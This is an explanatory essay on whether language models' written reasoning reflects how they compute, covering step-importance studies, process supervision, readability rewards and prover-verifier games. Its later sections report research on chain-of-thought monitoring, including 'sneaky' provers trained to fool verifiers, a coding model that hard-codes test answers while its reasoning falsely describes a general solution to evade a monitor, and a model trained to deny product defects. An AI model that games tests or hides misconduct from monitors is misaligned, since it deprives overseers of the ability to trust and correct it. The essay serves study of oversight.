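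The researchers' main example is 226 − 68. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, and together they favour 158. In Llama3-8B, the researchers selected the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four basic operations and matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time, accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems.

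The problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but together those rules favoured the correct answer slightly less strongly. Someone who carries correctly in every column doesn't have this problem, because that method doesn't choose an answer by combining the effects of many rules.

The rules and the circles may partly be two descriptions of the same thing, since a neuron that follows a circle repeating every 10 also follows a rule about last digits. Haiku's two paths also look like part of such a bag of rules. They are more than memorised answers, since the model uses the same last-digit feature for citations and tables. But the 36 + 59 case doesn't show that they would work on twenty-digit numbers.

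High accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned a general procedure for addition. A table containing 9,800 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would score 98% on them, the same as Llama3.1-8B, but fail on every number above 99. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that when a smaller Llama model with extra arithmetic training was tested on longer numbers, its accuracy collapsed, even though its internal representation of the last digit had improved. The paper cautions that longer numbers test both the model's ability to represent the number and its ability to apply the procedure to it. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that the procedure was a set of narrow rules, but it does show that the model can't be trusted with long sums.

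People's expectations also affect this evidence. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule from patterns they could recognise, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the models. They could identify no pattern in the neurons that fitted no type. The same problem arises when human experts describe a circuit (a set of internal parts that carries out a task) and others use that description as an answer key.

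Generalisation is easy to test in Nanda and colleagues' network, because researchers can check every possible sum. For most other tasks, they have to choose which new cases to try. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of a doctor who consults a model about an unusual illness. The model's record on similar cases would help, but the doctor doesn't yet know what the illness is, so can't tell which cases are similar. They argue that trust in a new case has to rest on something that persists from one case to the next, and that finding it requires looking at the process inside the model. They want evidence that a sound mechanism exists, that the model reliably uses it when it should, and that it controls the output instead of being overridden by weaker ones.

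Queloz and Beckmann also explain why a fluent account of carrying is persuasive. A pupil who can explain carrying can usually add four-digit numbers, because in people, being able to explain a method and being able to use it tend to go together. In a language model, separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the sum, so a perfect description of carrying is weak evidence that the model will get the next sum right.

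## Whether readers can tell which written steps mattered

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already finished the sum when it described carrying the 1. A chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its final answer, is a better candidate for explaining that answer because the model can use it. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so a result in the third line can affect the ninth.

*State over Tokens* (2025) treats a model's written steps as a store that lets a computation continue from one token to the next. The model may therefore use a sentence differently from how a reader understands it, and some sentences may have no effect on the answer. People take the steps for an account of the model's reasoning because writing them improves the answers and because they read as ordinary English, full of phrases such as "therefore" and "it follows that". The paper argues that these reasons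 don't support that conclusion.

### Grading solutions step by step

In process supervision, a model learns from graders' verdicts on each written step of its solution instead of on the final answer alone. The best-known early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which people labelled the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contain only computations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Everything else was negative, so a correct step was labelled negative if its computations were hard to verify. The researchers showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one particular path.

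Under a later rubric, in *VersaPRM* (2025), the grader must mark a step "BAD" if checking it takes extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references. Such rules probably make the labels more reliable, but they also favour reasoning that the grader finds familiar.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recounts that researchers have since automated much of the labelling, and that some now use formal proof tools for it. Graders can still disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas the ProcessBench benchmark counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

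Readers disagree even more about what a step contributes. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model graded the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions. The research team also graded 50 examples and agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. But in a comparison by type of step, apparently with stronger models, agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for the reasoning in between. The paper attributes the low agreement on reasoning to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds "new useful information".

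### Eighty readers and fifty questions

Researchers can test what a sentence contributes by removing it and seeing what changes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, and then asked people to predict the results.

Levy and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school-level word problems, which gave them 30 reasoning texts. To find out what a "target" sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target again. The models always chose the most probable next token, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new targets out of 10. The researchers counted 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand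 and found no mistakes.

Each of the 50 questions showed a problem, the model's text up to the target, and four marked sentences. Only one of the four changed the target when removed. As a hint, readers also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. All 80 readers had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

Readers picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader scored 48%. A background in science, familiarity with reasoning models, or more time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 10 of those 25 questions (40%), where guessing would give about six. Accuracy was even lower on the questions with the strongest agreement. Readers scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's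 texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. Their score on Qwen's texts was worse than guessing, which suggests that the tempting choice was often wrong.

One question is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The crucial earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious candidate, but the model wrote the same target without it, presumably because the number also appears in the problem.

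This example makes the 29% less damning than it sounds. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but the test doesn't show that it would have changed the answer, and both models solved every problem. Someone who wants to know why the total is 540 metres learns more from the sentence about the sprints than from the filler. Like other deletion tests, this one can also miss evidence that the text repeats. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back later. Still, Levy and colleagues show that people are bad at seeing how one sentence leads to the next, which makes a story about the model's train of thought unreliable.

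People may do better when the question is about the final answer. *GPO* (2025) describes a way to train models on the critical steps of their solutions. In its study, 50 students each chose the most critical of four steps in each of five solutions. Depending on the solution, 44% to 88% of them chose the step the method had identified. Five solutions is a very small sample, and the other three steps in each were random, so the method's choice may have stood out.

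### Measuring a step by its effect on the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the final answer directly. They cut off a model's text at some point, let the model finish it many times, and counted how often it reached a particular answer. They then did the same from a point one step later. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

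advantage = expected reward after the step − expected reward before it

The reward is 1 if the finished text reaches the answer in question and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is the chance of reaching it. Suppose 20 of 50 continuations reach the answer when they start just before a step, and 35 of 50 do when they start just after it. The chance rises from 40% to 70%, so the step's advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A step that makes the answer less likely has a negative advantage.

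The answer in question can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave, whether right or wrong. Du and colleagues mostly used the model's original answer because they wanted to know what had led the model to give it.

In a solution to a geometry problem, the model twice writes a sentence questioning whether it has made a mistake. The two sentences look equally important, but the first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

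Estimates from 50 continuations are noisy, and a single comparison can miss changes smaller than about 0.28. Du and colleagues therefore pooled the estimates from neighbouring steps and looked for sudden jumps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 0.1. They found such steps using half of the continuations and checked them with the other half, which confirmed 97% to 99% of them.

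### Right answers are harder to read than wrong ones

The solutions came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Each model solved 180 mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to competition questions, ten times. The results below are for the smallest model with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Only 1.8% of its steps were consequential.

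Four language models with up to 32 billion parameters judged the steps. Each model saw the problem, the correct answer and the whole solution, and rated the advantage of each step. Their score was average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that were consequential, averaged as the judge flags more steps. The best model scored 0.065. Guessing scores about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the labels are estimates.

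Du and colleagues then trained the same four models on labelled steps, and the trained judges did much better, mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Score of a perfect judge | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the 0.5% they rated highest | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| The same for a perfect judge | about 61% | 72% |

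The steps that the trained judges were surest about in wrong answers were consequential about as often as is possible given the noise, but most of their surest choices in right answers were mistakes. A larger judge did hardly any better, and the pattern was the same for solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model.

Part of the gap between right and wrong solutions may come from an easy cue. In wrong solutions, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, as if the model had made the answer up at the end, and a judge can learn to flag that step without understanding the rest of the solution. The gap also depends on which answer the researchers track. When they measured progress towards the correct answer instead of the model's own, the trained judges did worse overall, and relative to guessing they did at least as well on right solutions as on wrong ones. The two measures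 are the same for right solutions, so the change probably comes from the wrong ones. It seems easier to tell from the text which step led a model to its particular wrong answer than which step made it miss the right one.

Even so, the low scores on right answers are a problem for anyone overseeing a model that is usually right. If it is right 95% of the time, nearly all its written reasoning accompanies right answers. Going by the table, 84 to 92 of every 100 steps that a trained judge picked out in that reasoning would have made no real difference. The scores are better for the other 5%, but the reader doesn't know in advance which answers those are. A reader might also hope to learn from right answers how the model found a solution and whether its method will work again.

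As models improve, there may also be fewer decisive steps to find. Du and colleagues measured the share of solutions in which the model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards. This share rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, and from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its thinking mode. In these solutions the written steps may be sensible, but the model would probably have reached the correct answer anyway.

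They also gave the smallest model 100 online posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95 times. It still wrote almost as many sentences weighing both sides as it had without the hint.

How well readers can tell which steps mattered also depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1 and another large model would give. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before a second model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the text and the probes became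 informative at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Expressions of doubt or sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift, so such remarks aren't just for show. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and then keep writing without changing its probability.

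### Valid steps that change nothing

A step with no advantage can still be necessary to the argument. Suppose a model works out 12 × 15 by writing 12 × 10 = 120, then 12 × 5 = 60, then 120 + 60 = 180. If it would always reach 180 from any point in this working, each line has an advantage of 0. But a pupil needs all three lines, and a reader can use them to confirm that 180 is right. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical formula, where working out one part can be essential to the result even though the model was always going to get that part right.

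A judge who calls 12 × 5 = 60 important may understand the argument and be wrong only about the model. This is a good defence of process supervision, because its graders mostly check whether steps are valid and useful. It doesn't fully excuse the judges in the experiment, since their instructions defined the quantity they had to estimate. A valid step doesn't show what the model relied on, and neither does Haiku's account of carrying.

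The defence also assumes that readers check the steps. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of fact-checking with 68 people, correct reasoning increased trust in a model's answer, but so did wording that expressed certainty.

### Looking for the important steps inside the model

Probes of a model's activations might find the steps that mattered if readers can't. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (ICML 2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues studied five models' correct solutions to mathematics problems. They called a step important if the model could no longer reliably reach the correct answer without it. To find these steps, they removed sentences one by one for as long as the model still got the answer right at least four times out of five.

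When signals from inside the model set the order in which sentences were removed, 18% to 31% of the sentences were left at the end. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the order by reading the text, 31% to 43% were left, so it was worse at identifying sentences the model could do without. It did worse even than a random order, although the random version had more sentences to try removing.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. They worked before the model had written any later steps that used the current one. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, also from ICML 2026, similarly reports that simple probes can predict a sentence's importance, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to sample hundreds of continuations.

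The comparison somewhat favours the probes. They had training examples and Gemini had none, though a smaller text model that had them also fell short of the probes. The labels came partly from the model's internal signals, and the researchers left out borderline steps. Half of the test steps were important, whereas only about 2% were consequential in Du and colleagues' data. If 20 of 1,000 steps were important, a probe that correctly classified 80% of both important and unimportant steps would find 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 196 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

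Probes also worked about as well on the internal activity of a different model that had merely read the solution. That model had only the text to go on, so the text must contain much of the information about which steps mattered, even though Gemini did not report it when asked.

The evidence for probes is weaker when the answer is wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied failed solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, looking for the step after which the model had almost no chance of recovering. No single probe located this step more accurately than a rule that picked a late step using only the length of the text. The task is difficult partly because whether a mistake is fatal can depend on what the model writes afterwards, and a probe that reads only the steps so far lacks that information.

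## What happens when models are rewarded for readable reasoning

Readers struggle to tell which steps in a chain of thought mattered. One response is to train models to write more readable reasoning, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If part of the reward depends on how the reasoning reads, human expectations become part of the training, as they did when Fel and colleagues trained image networks on the ClickMe maps. This may change how the model reasons, or only what it writes.

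### A reward for staying in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which earned rewards only for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company left out human-written solutions because imitating people might keep the model from finding better ways to reason. Accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of the model's training text.

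For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It also added a reward for language consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If a chain of thought for an English question has 400 words and 20 of them are Chinese, the language reward is 380 / 400 = 0.95. Training adds this to the reward for the answer.

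The formula measures only what language the words are in. Four hundred random English words would earn the full 1.00, while clear reasoning that switches between languages would lose marks. In the terms Jin, Li and Hamarneh use, this reward encourages an understandable form without constraining the content. A model can still add numbers by any method, as long as it writes in English.

Other developers have made the reward stricter. In the training recipe of *R3S* (2026), a program checks whether the reasoning and the answer are both in the target language. The text must also pass checks on format and repetition. A response that fails any check gets a reward of 0, while one that passes them all gets 1 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. When the target language isn't English, a model that reasons in English therefore gets less reward for a correct answer than it would for a wrong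 answer that passes every check.

DeepSeek tested the effects of its language reward in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, once with the reward and once without. The model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left performance in mathematics about the same, but made performance in coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer text they can read.

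This is weak evidence that readable reasoning is worse reasoning, because it comes from one small model and two benchmarks, only one of which showed a loss. Comparing the two full-sized models doesn't settle the question either, because the company changed so much else between them that none of the differences in their scores can be attributed to readability. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), but slightly better on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) and much better in programming contests, where it beat 96.3% of human competitors and R1-Zero beat 80.4%.

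### Text that trains models well and tires readers

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stays in one language, but people still find it hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared it with three easier kinds of text to find out whether the best text for training a model is also the clearest to people.

Their questions are about events that overlap in time. One gives a list of a man's jobs with dates and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. For each training question, the researchers prepared four texts leading to the answer:

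- R1's own reasoning, from cases where its answer was correct.
- A summary of that reasoning in under 100 words, by the language model GPT-4o-mini.
- An explanation of the answer, also by GPT-4o-mini.
- A short text that a program assembled from fixed rules. It names the time relation ("during") and quotes the relevant line from the list.

The researchers trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to imitate each kind of text. All except Qwen3-8B answered most accurately after training on R1's reasoning.

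They also recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether they could follow each step without confusion. The middle column of the table averages these six ratings. The last column shows how mentally demanding people rated the task, where lower is better.

| Text | Ease of following | Mental demand |
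|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning | 3.4 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.5 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.3 | 2.92 |
| Rule-based text | 4.8 | 2.31 |

R1's texts trained most of the models best, although people found them the hardest to follow. The text people liked most was among the worst for training. Length could explain both the ratings and the training results, so the study doesn't show that models benefit from a kind of reasoning that is foreign to us. R1's texts are long and rambling, and a reader can find ten paragraphs of ordinary English exhausting even when no step is strange. The rule-based text has only two steps, so it was bound to be easier to follow. A long text also gives a model many more worked details to learn from. And R1's rating of 3.4 is still above the middle of the scale, which would be surprising if people couldn't understand the reasoning.

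The ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness, although the researchers use that name for two of their six questions. For those two, raters judged whether the text had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts provided. They weren't asked whether the text reflected how the model got its answer, and they had no way of knowing.

In a second experiment, reported in a longer paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same researchers trained models on rule-based texts that were deliberately wrong. Each text named the wrong time relation and quoted an irrelevant line, but ended with the correct answer. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B got 63.9% of the questions about overlapping events right, compared with 60.3% after training on the answers alone and 52.9% after training on the correct texts. A small Llama model trained on the wrong texts wrote that it needed the line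 about a Royal Air Force college, and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

Wrong texts were not better in general. Correct texts gave the best results on another set of questions, and answers alone did on a third. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, wrong texts did slightly worse than either alternative. The models could also do well on these questions without writing anything first, so they had little need for the steps. Still, the text in the Royal Air Force example is short, orderly and easy to read but has nothing to do with the answer that follows it, and a reward for readability would not penalise it.

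Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on one kind of text and give users another. A reader's sense of having understood is a weak measure of legibility. A stricter test is whether the reader can tell a right solution from a wrong one.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the stricter measure in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. At OpenAI, they trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training, although the answers were still right. The researchers gave solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate with the later solutions, especially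 on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. The verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is a much larger one, with about a thousand times the verifier's computing power in the main experiment, and its instructions tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover must write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover must write wrong ones that do. Each round has the same steps:

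1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier provers, half of them right and half wrong, until it tends to score the right ones higher.
2. They train a fresh prover in both roles against this verifier. The sneaky prover looks for mistakes the verifier misses.
3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material for the next round.

Each verifier learns from the wrong solutions that fooled its predecessor, so the helpful prover has to convince a more careful verifier each time. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in a stable outcome of an idealised version of the game, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions. The verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution that any prover of that kind could write. Real models only approximate this outcome.

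The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whatever its answer. If it scores above the average, the reward is the difference when the solution suits the prover's role and minus the difference when it doesn't. In the invented example below, the average score is 2, and the last two columns show the reward each role would get for the same solutions.

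| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference | Helpful | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C, correct | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct, but the verifier rates it as unconvincing, so the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for the wrong solutions B and D. If C used a sound method that the verifier could not follow, training would steer the prover away from that method and towards ones the verifier can follow.

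### The legibility tax

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover also solved substantially more problems than the original model, but still fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

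The prover had learned to write for a small language model, but its solutions also became easier for people to check, even though the contractors played no part in the training. The sneaky prover's solutions seemed to become harder to check, as its mistakes became subtler. One late example is sound except that it turns a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The contractors caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed.

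The results depended on the size of the verifier. When it was as large as the prover, the prover became very accurate but hard for people to follow. When it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and the prover was both weak and hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed either case. But the first result makes sense, because a verifier as capable as the prover doesn't need every step spelled out, so training doesn't push the prover to include them.

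They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without checking its answers against the correct ones. With enough training, the prover learned to fool the verifier and got fewer than 20% of its problems right. Several rounds of this made the verifier harder to fool, but another pilot with design flaws showed no clear improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. So the game depends on an answer key that people's opinions can't change, such as the one for school mathematics. Many of the questions on which people would most like a checkable argument have no such key.

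A solution can be easy to check without explaining how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues write that legibility lets a reader verify a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would do very well in their game because it is easy to check, even though it doesn't describe how the model added the numbers.

### One model to solve, another to translate

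Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell partly because the same text had to help the model find the answer and give the reader a clear argument that the answer was right. They suggested training one model to be accurate and a second to turn the first model's working into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a version that a small verifier can check. This version must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A second, "sneaky" translator is given the correct answer and writes an argument for a different one, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before. If the solver's answer is wrong, the first translator loses reward when its version is more convincing than average,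 and the loss grows with how convincing the version is.

The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems in school mathematics.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The comparison probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. That game's prover had to write its proof without working the problem out first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be a main reason for its low score. They also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report only that the texts became shorter and better organised.

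Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker standard than faithfulness in the usual sense. If a solver added 36 and 59 by Haiku's two paths, a translation that used the schoolbook method would still count as faithful, and the verifier might well score it higher because that method is easy to check. The reward would not favour a translation that kept the solver's method.

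This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to check the answer, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the solver chose one plan over another, or whether to trust it with the next problem. Researchers could test for the stronger kind of faithfulness by changing a step in the solver's working and seeing whether the translation changes to match. Even a translator that passed this test would be faithful only to the solver's written steps, which may not be what produced the answer.

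### Is strange text useful?

If making reasoning readable hurts performance, we might expect models that aren't rewarded for readability to drift into text that works better for them but that people can't read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models, seemed to show this. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and another model, GPT-4o, scored how hard the reasoning was to read. R1 averaged 4.30, where higher means harder to read, and some of its chains of thought were gibberish.

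The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 often without seeing anything like that, and repeated the test in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. R1's weights are public, so various companies run copies. The original test used a copy hosted by Targon, and the repeat used the same code with a copy hosted by Novita.

| | Targon's copy | Novita's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
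| Share scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The most plausible explanation is that something was wrong with Targon's copy. Of its 60 least legible answers, 42 were wrong. On the questions where its reasoning was worst, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's copy. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, the copy that used it should have done better.

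The study's author, who writes as Jozdien, found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien also said that the grader had given some bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. This is a familiar problem with scores based on a reader's impression of a text, even when the reader is a model.

Jozdien and nostalgebraist still disagree about whether the remaining strange text is useful. Jozdien points out that it could help a model more than writing nothing, even if clear text would help more. In the original study, Jozdien had also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. Clearer reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others. nostalgebraist claimed only that the gibberish was no more helpful than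 legible reasoning, and suspects that it was useless altogether but did not test this.

OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain, because its odd wording can't be blamed on a faulty copy. Its chains of thought include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Some researchers see these as drift, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise odd wording, so a habit can spread even if it serves no purpose. Others suspect that the words have acquired new meanings for the model, or that they let it do more computation before it answers. Repeating the same word probably isn't a way to save space, but a model might still do worse without the repetitions.

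Milder oddities that make reasoning less readable often resemble a different kind of human writing. DeepSeek V3.2, trained with a penalty for long reasoning, drops verbs and shortens words as it goes on, and may write "Dg" for "Dog". The model processes text in tokens, and "Dg" takes two tokens where "Dog" takes one, so the abbreviation saves nothing. It is better explained as an imitation of the hurried notes that people write than as the start of a compressed language.

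These results show that the readability of a chain of thought is poor evidence of whether the model's method is familiar. Future models may still stop writing in readable English.

### Why overseers want readable reasoning

The best argument for rewarding readability is safety. AI agents now carry out long tasks, and developers have other models read the agents' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside safety training, tests of behaviour and code reviews. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* adds that developers on a budget may use weak models as monitors, and these need reasoning they can follow.

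A chain of thought doesn't need to be a complete account of the computation to be useful for monitoring. If an agent writes that it will hard-code the expected answers, that sentence gives the monitor important information even if half of the others had no effect on what the agent did. Human standards are also more appropriate here than in grading a heat map, because a warning is only useful if someone can read it.

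Monitoring also depends on models not controlling what their reasoning reveals. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models have this control by asking them to reason under restrictions. When told to think about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. Models were better at following such instructions in their final answers.

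Building a monitor's verdicts into the reward is risky, though it is the obvious way to use them. Penalising content in a chain of thought can teach a model to leave that content out.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, looked for a reward that doesn't rely on a monitor's verdict. They separate three ways monitoring can fail. The chain of thought may lack the information the monitor needs, may contain it in a form nobody can read, or may state it clearly and the monitor may still reach the wrong verdict. Their method addresses the first of these failures.

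The idea is that an informative chain of thought should make the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The program then works out how probable each output is after its own chain and after the others:

reward = log(probability after its own chain) − log(average probability after all the chains)

The full formula also divides by the length of the output. Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, and one of the outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally probable after every chain, reading its own chain would not help a monitor predict it, and the reward would be 0.

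This formula does not require ordinary English, so a model could earn a high reward by starting its reasoning with "banana" whenever it was about to cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. In the original model, "banana" did not lead to cheating, so giving it that meaning would incur the penalty. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains, because a monitor is most likely to miss something there.

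One experiment began with a small coding model that earlier training had taught to cheat and hide it from a monitor. Its programs passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. Its chain of thought often described a general solution when the program only contained the expected answers. This reasoning was readable and matched what a person would expect, but it was false. The last column of the table is for a comparison model trained with a reward for longer reasoning.

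| | Before | After | Longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that pass the hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Honest programs it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Out of 100 programs, the number that cheat without being caught falls from about 85 to about 17. Most of the improvement comes from the model cheating less, and the monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating. After training, the chain of thought also describes the program's actual strategy more often.

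The results were better for a customer-service model that had learned to deny defects in products. It denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations before the training and 24.5% afterwards, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained a larger model to reason briefly, which saves money but leaves out steps. They had a language model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. The final score is the square root of the product of the two grades, so a complete chain (4) that is barely readable (1) scores 2. On graduate-level science questions, training for brevity lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

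This last test again relies on a human standard, because the top grade for legibility requires reasoning that a person could fully understand without help. A tidy but untrue chain of thought could score well, so the researchers also checked whether the text affected the output, using Du and colleagues' measure to identify steps that change the chance of reaching the model's answer. The share of the shortened chains with at least one such step rose from 37.4% to between 40.9% and 41.9%, depending on the settings. The test used fewer than 200 questions, so a difference that small could be due to chance. In tests on harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether the model would comply, but the text's measured influence on the output did not increase.

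So developers can reward a chain of thought for being informative without telling the model which steps to write. It is still unknown whether the benefit would last through further training or hold up against a model trying to evade its monitor.

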